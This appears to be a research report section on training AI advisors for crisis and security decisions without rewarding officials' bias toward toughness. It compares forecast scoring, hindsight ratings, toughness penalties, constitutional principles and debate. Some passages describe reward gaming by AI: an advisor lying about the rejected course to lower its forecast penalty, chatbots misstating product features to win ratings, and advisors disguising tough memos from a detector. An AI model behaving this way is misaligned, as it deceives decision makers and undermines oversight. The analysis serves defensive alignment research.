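A developer could train an AI advisor by scoring its forecasts against what happened, so that part of the training wouldn't depend on officials' approval. This has worked for ordinary news questions, including some about wars. But results can't teach an advisor what to recommend in a crisis, because nobody sees what the rejected course would have led to. Other designs show raters the consequences before they rate advice, subtract a penalty for toughness from the reward, replace ratings with written principles, or have two advisors argue with each other. No published study appears to have used any of these designs to train a model to give security advice.

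### Scoring forecasts

A memo that recommends a show of force usually relies on a forecast, for example that a rival will release a seized ship once warships appear. A developer can have the advisor state the forecast as a probability, then compare that probability with what happens. A common measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

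Suppose the advisor's own estimate is that a threat has a 50 per cent chance of working. If it says 50 per cent, its penalty is 0.25 whatever happens. If it says 80 per cent, its penalty is 0.04 if the threat works and 0.64 if it fails, or 0.34 on average. For an estimate q and a stated probability p, the expected penalty is:

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term depends only on how uncertain the event is. The second is zero only if the advisor states its real estimate, so exaggerating in either direction worsens its expected score. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

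Officials might well prefer the memo with the 80 per cent estimate, since raters tend to like confident prose. Rewarding the advisor only for being right wouldn't discourage the exaggeration, as *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out. If the advisor earned a point whenever the outcome it called more likely happened, it would earn the same point for saying 51 per cent as for saying 99.

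In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way on yes-or-no questions about news events. One question, dated December 2025, was whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a formal ceasefire before March 1, 2026. The model saw only articles from before the forecast date. A separate system, which did not see the forecast, then used later reporting to decide whether the event had happened, so nobody's opinion of the forecast entered the training.

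After the model was trained on 7,076 questions with the Brier score as the reward, its average score on 965 new questions improved from 0.186 to 0.165. A forecaster who gave every new question a probability of 28.5 per cent, the share of those events that happened, would have scored 0.204. The average gap between the model's stated probabilities and how often the events happened also fell, from 11 percentage points to 6.

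In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search for its own evidence and forecast the same event on several dates, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasting tasks. On new events, the model's most likely answer was right 50.5 per cent of the time, up from 41.6 per cent, and its Brier score also improved. Training on several dates per event worked better than training on one.

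The details of training can undermine a proper scoring rule. A common method compares several answers to one question and divides their rewards by how widely the rewards vary. Ye and colleagues prove that this division can pull a model away from honest probabilities, and both teams left the division out. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that long training on outcomes can also push forecasts towards 0 or 100 per cent. An agency that bought an advisor trained on results would still need to check it for overconfidence.

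Outcome scoring should help most with how an advisor describes a problem. An advisor that routinely exaggerated a rival's hostility would lose points on every question about what the rival did next. But forecasting agents have been weak on this kind of question. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, expert human forecasters found that leading agents' main strategic failures were in assessing leaders' incentives and judging whether those leaders would follow through on stated plans, which is most of what the official in the strait example needs to know.

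### Why results can't grade a recommendation

News supplies thousands of questions a year, but crises are rare. Jost and colleagues studied records of presidential meetings that contain 950 decisions about adversaries over four decades. Old crises are hard to use because the model's training data includes how they ended. For this reason, Ye and colleagues used only events that happened after their model's release. Asking about one crisis on several dates produces more training questions, but the answers all depend on the same outcome.

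Results can also come too late. Turtel and colleagues' questions took between 7 and 90 days to settle, but in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) note that the consequences of a diplomatic decision may unfold over months or years and are hard to attribute to any single choice. The agency may have replaced the advisor more than once in that time.

A harder problem is that the government follows only one course of action. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) observes that a decision maker therefore can't tell whether important information about the other courses was missing. An advisor could even improve its score by lying about those courses.

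Suppose the advisor estimates that talks have a 60 per cent chance of recovering the ship and a show of force has a 20 per cent chance. If it reports both honestly, the leader chooses talks, and the advisor's expected penalty is 0.24. If it says that talks have only a 10 per cent chance, the leader chooses force, and the expected penalty is 0.16, because the failure of force is easier to predict. The advisor is not penalised for lying about talks, since the talks never take place. The same incentive would favour talks in crises where their result is more predictable than that of force.

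This didn't affect Turtel and colleagues' model, whose forecasts had no influence on the events. It would arise if officials acted on an advisor's forecasts and the developer then trained the advisor on the results. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) treats it as a known limit of proper scoring and lists several ways around it. One is for the leader to sometimes choose at random, so that any forecast might be tested, but no leader is likely to decide at random whether to send warships.

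*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes a more practical method, which rewards each of two competing forecasters only for the amount by which it beats the other. Steering the leader towards a predictable course makes forecasting easier for both, so neither gains from it. The paper proves that this competition removes the incentive to influence the decision, but its experiments use only a toy environment.

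Even perfect forecasts wouldn't settle what to do. Suppose two officials agree that a show of force has an even chance of freeing the ship, and both value freeing it at 1. One values failure at −0.5, which makes force worth 0.25 on average. The other values failure at −2, which makes force worth −0.5. Pozniak and Sania point out that governments pursue security, legitimacy, economic advantage and political survival at the same time, so defining success is "partly a political act."

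Choosing the questions takes a similar judgement. If the developer asks only whether the rival released the ship, a release after quiet talks counts the same as a release after an exchange of fire. An advisor could forecast that answer perfectly and still leave out what matters most to the decision.

Simulated worlds avoid some of these problems, because researchers can run them again with a different choice. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, had hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations to test methods for forecasting what would have happened under other choices. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) does something similar for AI with Freeciv, a strategy game modelled on the Civilization series. Researchers can generate as many rare events as they want in the game and see how they end without waiting years.

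But the best forecaster in a simulated world may not be the best advisor. In *CivWorldBench* (2026), the models Opus and Sol improved another player's decisions more than Kimi did, although Kimi scored higher on ordinary forecasting. In one case, Opus noticed that the player had mistaken a possible loss for a certain one, and its advice saved two cities. In another, Sol recommended raising taxes to pay for defences against an attack that never came, which slowed the player's research. Officials who fear blame for a missed threat might still have rated Sol's advice highly.

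### Judging advice after its consequences

Raters could also see the results of advice before they judge it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary ratings depend on what the rater expects to happen, and that an AI system can raise its ratings by making those expectations too optimistic. Their method simulates the user's decision and its result, then shows both to the rater before asking for a rating.

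They tested it with shopping advice. A chatbot could see the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. One customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, which none of the three had. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that two did, while one trained with hindsight said that none did. A larger language model played the customers and raters during training, but the researchers then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people. They scored the benefit to the customer from −1, for a product that lacks the required feature, to 1, for the cheapest product that has it.

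| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the advice (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they learned what they had bought. An agency that surveyed officials right after they read a memo could miss an equally large fault. Hindsight also improved results in simulated tests of restaurant and course recommendations.

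However, the strait is harder to simulate than the shop. Instead of just looking up whether a television has 8K resolution, the simulator has to predict how a rival government would react to warships, which is the point on which the two memos differ.

Liang and colleagues show that hindsight can help even if the outcomes come from the AI's own model of the world. The simulation doesn't depend on what the advisor told the user, so the advisor can't improve its rating by making its advice sound more promising. This protects against manipulation, but the simulator itself may be biased. Suppose talks and force would each succeed half the time in reality, but force succeeds 70 per cent of the time in the simulator. Raters who prefer whichever memo led to success, and choose at random when both succeed or both fail, would pick the memo recommending force 60 per cent of the time. Fair raters would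 then produce the same lean as the hawkish office in the earlier example.

It is hard to say whose simulation officials should trust. The supplier could use one of its own models to play the rival, but none of the models in Payne's nuclear games ever made a concession. With a rival like that, talks would fail however good the advice was. The Pentagon could build the simulator, but its planners may share the raters' assumptions about what adversaries respect. It would be safer to use several simulators built by people who disagree about the rival, and to discard any rating that changes with the simulator. However, the remaining ratings would come mainly from the easier cases.

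Hindsight also doesn't remove raters' fear of blame. An official who expects more blame for failed talks than for a failed show of force may judge a simulation in which talks fail more harshly than one in which force fails. Waiting for real consequences would avoid arguments about the simulator, but raters would again face a delay and wouldn't know what the other course would have led to.

### A penalty for toughness

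Instead of changing the ratings, a developer could correct the reward they produce. Shapira and colleagues propose this for sycophancy. Their corrected reward is:

r − λ × A

Here r is the original reward, A is 1 if the answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the size of the penalty. They prove that the right penalty gives the model closest to the fully trained one among all models that agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting model did. Training can still improve the answers in other ways.

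To adapt the method, let A be 1 when a memo recommends the tougher course. The penalty then becomes:

λ = (1/β) × ln(m_tough / m_mild)

As before, β is the optimisation pressure. The two m terms are the averages of e^(βr) over the starting model's tough and mild memos. If the formula gives a negative number, the penalty is set to zero. In the simple example where officials chose the tougher memo 60 per cent of the time, toughness added 0.405 to the reward, so the penalty is 0.405 at any pressure. Subtracting it removes the reward gap, and the advisor gives tough advice 50 per cent of the time, as it did before training.

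There is no particular reason to think that starting share is right. Shapira and colleagues apply their penalty only when the user holds a false belief, and in those cases more agreement is always worse, but there is no comparable set of crises in which toughness is always wrong.

Suppose force is the wiser course in half of an agency's crises, officials would choose the wiser memo 80 per cent of the time if both were equally tough, and toughness still adds 0.405. Without any penalty, an advisor that started at 50 per cent would recommend the wiser course more than 99 per cent of the time at pressure 5, because the difference in quality outweighs the lean towards toughness. The basic version of the method, a separate penalty for each crisis, would change nothing where talks were wiser but would hold tough advice at 50 per cent where force was wiser, so it would do far more harm than the lean.

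Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty for all questions, which limits only the average. In this example the penalty would again be 0.405 and would work well. But if force were wiser in 70 per cent of the crises, holding the average at 50 per cent would take a penalty of about 1.6. The advisor would then recommend talks in 29 per cent of the crises where force was wiser.

Setting the penalty from the lean itself, as measured by officials' choices between quality-matched pairs, would work better, but the measurement would have to be precise. If an audit of 400 choices found that officials picked the tougher memo 60 per cent of the time, the true figure could plausibly be between 55 and 65 per cent. With a penalty of 0.405, the advisor's share of tough advice on close calls at pressure 5 could then be between 26 and 74 per cent.

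The developer would also need a detector, probably another model, to decide which memos were tough. Training would favour any tough memo that the detector missed. Suppose it missed one in ten tough memos, perhaps because they described a blockade as an inspection scheme. At pressure 5, these disguised memos would grow from 5 to 29 per cent of the advisor's output. The total share of tough advice would still rise, from 50 to 62 per cent, and more of it would be hard for the agency to recognise.

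Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this danger for agreement, which a model can express by choosing what to emphasise. They haven't tested their correction in training, but they cite work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy. However, agreement with a known falsehood is much easier to define than toughness, which can appear in the choice of means, the refusal to compromise or the description of the problem.

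### Written principles instead of ratings

In Constitutional AI, a language model judges answers against a written list of principles, and its judgements replace people's in training the reward model. Shapira and colleagues consider their results evidence for such methods, which could avoid passing on raters' biases. A principle for judging the AI advisor might be "Prefer the advice most likely to achieve the government's stated aims without unacceptable harm or expense, and give no credit for firmness in itself."

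People can read and dispute a principle before training begins, which they can hardly do with thousands of ratings. But the model that applies the principle still has to decide how much harm is acceptable, and existing models differ greatly in how readily they recommend force. A developer could check how much the choice of model matters by having several models apply the same principle to the same memos. If their choices differed, the principle would be too vague to settle which memo was better.

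The closest test on security matters used prompt instructions, not training. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, an instruction to write about de-escalation more than halved a small model's escalation score. A more neutral instruction, to balance objectives against the chance of unwanted reactions from adversaries, cut the score by 28 per cent. Each instruction added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800 words.

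The wording of a principle can therefore introduce a bias, as the wording of a rating form can. An instruction to consider de-escalation favours one kind of answer before the model is given any facts about the crisis. If the Pentagon wrote the principles, its leaders' preferences could influence the advisor through them, although people could at least challenge the principles if the department published them. Officials would still have to state their aims and decide how much risk to accept.

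### Debate between opposed advisors

An agency could also have one AI system argue for force and another for talks, with an official as the judge. *AI safety via debate* (2018) proposed debate between AI systems as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. The hope is that false claims are harder to defend when an opponent can attack them. The paper also noted that a judge who already believes a false claim might reject any argument against it.

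In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this with 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged factual claims about the disease, either after a debate or after questioning a single AI advisor that argued for the right answer half the time. Debate raised their accuracy from 63 to 70 per cent, while the single advisor left it at about 60 per cent.

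Sceptics and people with mainstream views both gained about 7 percentage points from debate. The advantage of debate over a single advisor was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views but only 4.7 points for sceptics, because sceptics also improved with the single advisor. The 4.7-point advantage could be chance.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief, for instance that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41 to 58 per cent, while a single advisor made no significant difference. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 46 to 65 per cent. Discussion among the judges after the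 debate added nothing. An agency that used debate might therefore do better to collect separate votes than to have an office agree on a verdict.

AI judges were less reliable. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold false beliefs, its accuracy fell from 13 to 8 per cent after debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4 to 20 per cent. A supplier that used a model as a hawkish judge to save officials' time could not assume that debate would correct the judge's false beliefs.

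Style can also sway human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, extra length, fallacies or an early framing of the case. These techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The researchers kept only debates in which the technique had swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary debates. Still, an advisor arguing for force could draw on plenty of military jargon.

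One advisor may also be more persuasive than the other from the start. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold, at least when the judge is an AI. If both advisors in the debate about the strait were copies of a model that leaned towards force, the case for talks might sound weaker than it should.

All the debates with human judges were about questions with a correct answer, which a debate about the strait would lack. An official who expects blame for failed talks could hear both cases, understand them perfectly and still choose force. Debate would ensure that the official heard a serious case for talks, but the official would still make the choice, and any bias could still affect it.

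The effect would also depend on how the developer used the verdicts. If each advisor always argued its assigned side, training on verdicts wouldn't change what either recommended. The advisor arguing for talks might learn to present them as a show of strength, though, which could be honest or misleading. If the developer instead used the verdicts to train a single advisor that chose its own recommendation, every verdict would again be an approval signal.

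| Design | What it removes | What it needs | How it fails | Tests on security advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome scoring | Officials' approval of forecasts | Many events with clear and fairly quick results | Crises are few, and the rejected course has no result | Geopolitical forecasts only, not recommendations |
| Hindsight feedback | The reward for raising false hopes | A simulator that raters have reason to trust | The simulator favours force or talks | None found; tests cover shopping, restaurants and courses |
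| Toughness penalty | A measured reward gap | A precise measure of the lean and a reliable detector | It blocks good tough advice, or rewards disguised toughness | None found; the method is theoretical |
| Written principles | Individual officials' ratings | Agreed aims and a model to apply them | The wording or the judging model has its own lean | Prompts in one wargame with a small model; no training |
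| Debate | Reliance on one advisor's case | Equally able advisors and open-minded judges | Style or the judge's prior views decide the winner | None found; tests with human judges cover factual questions |
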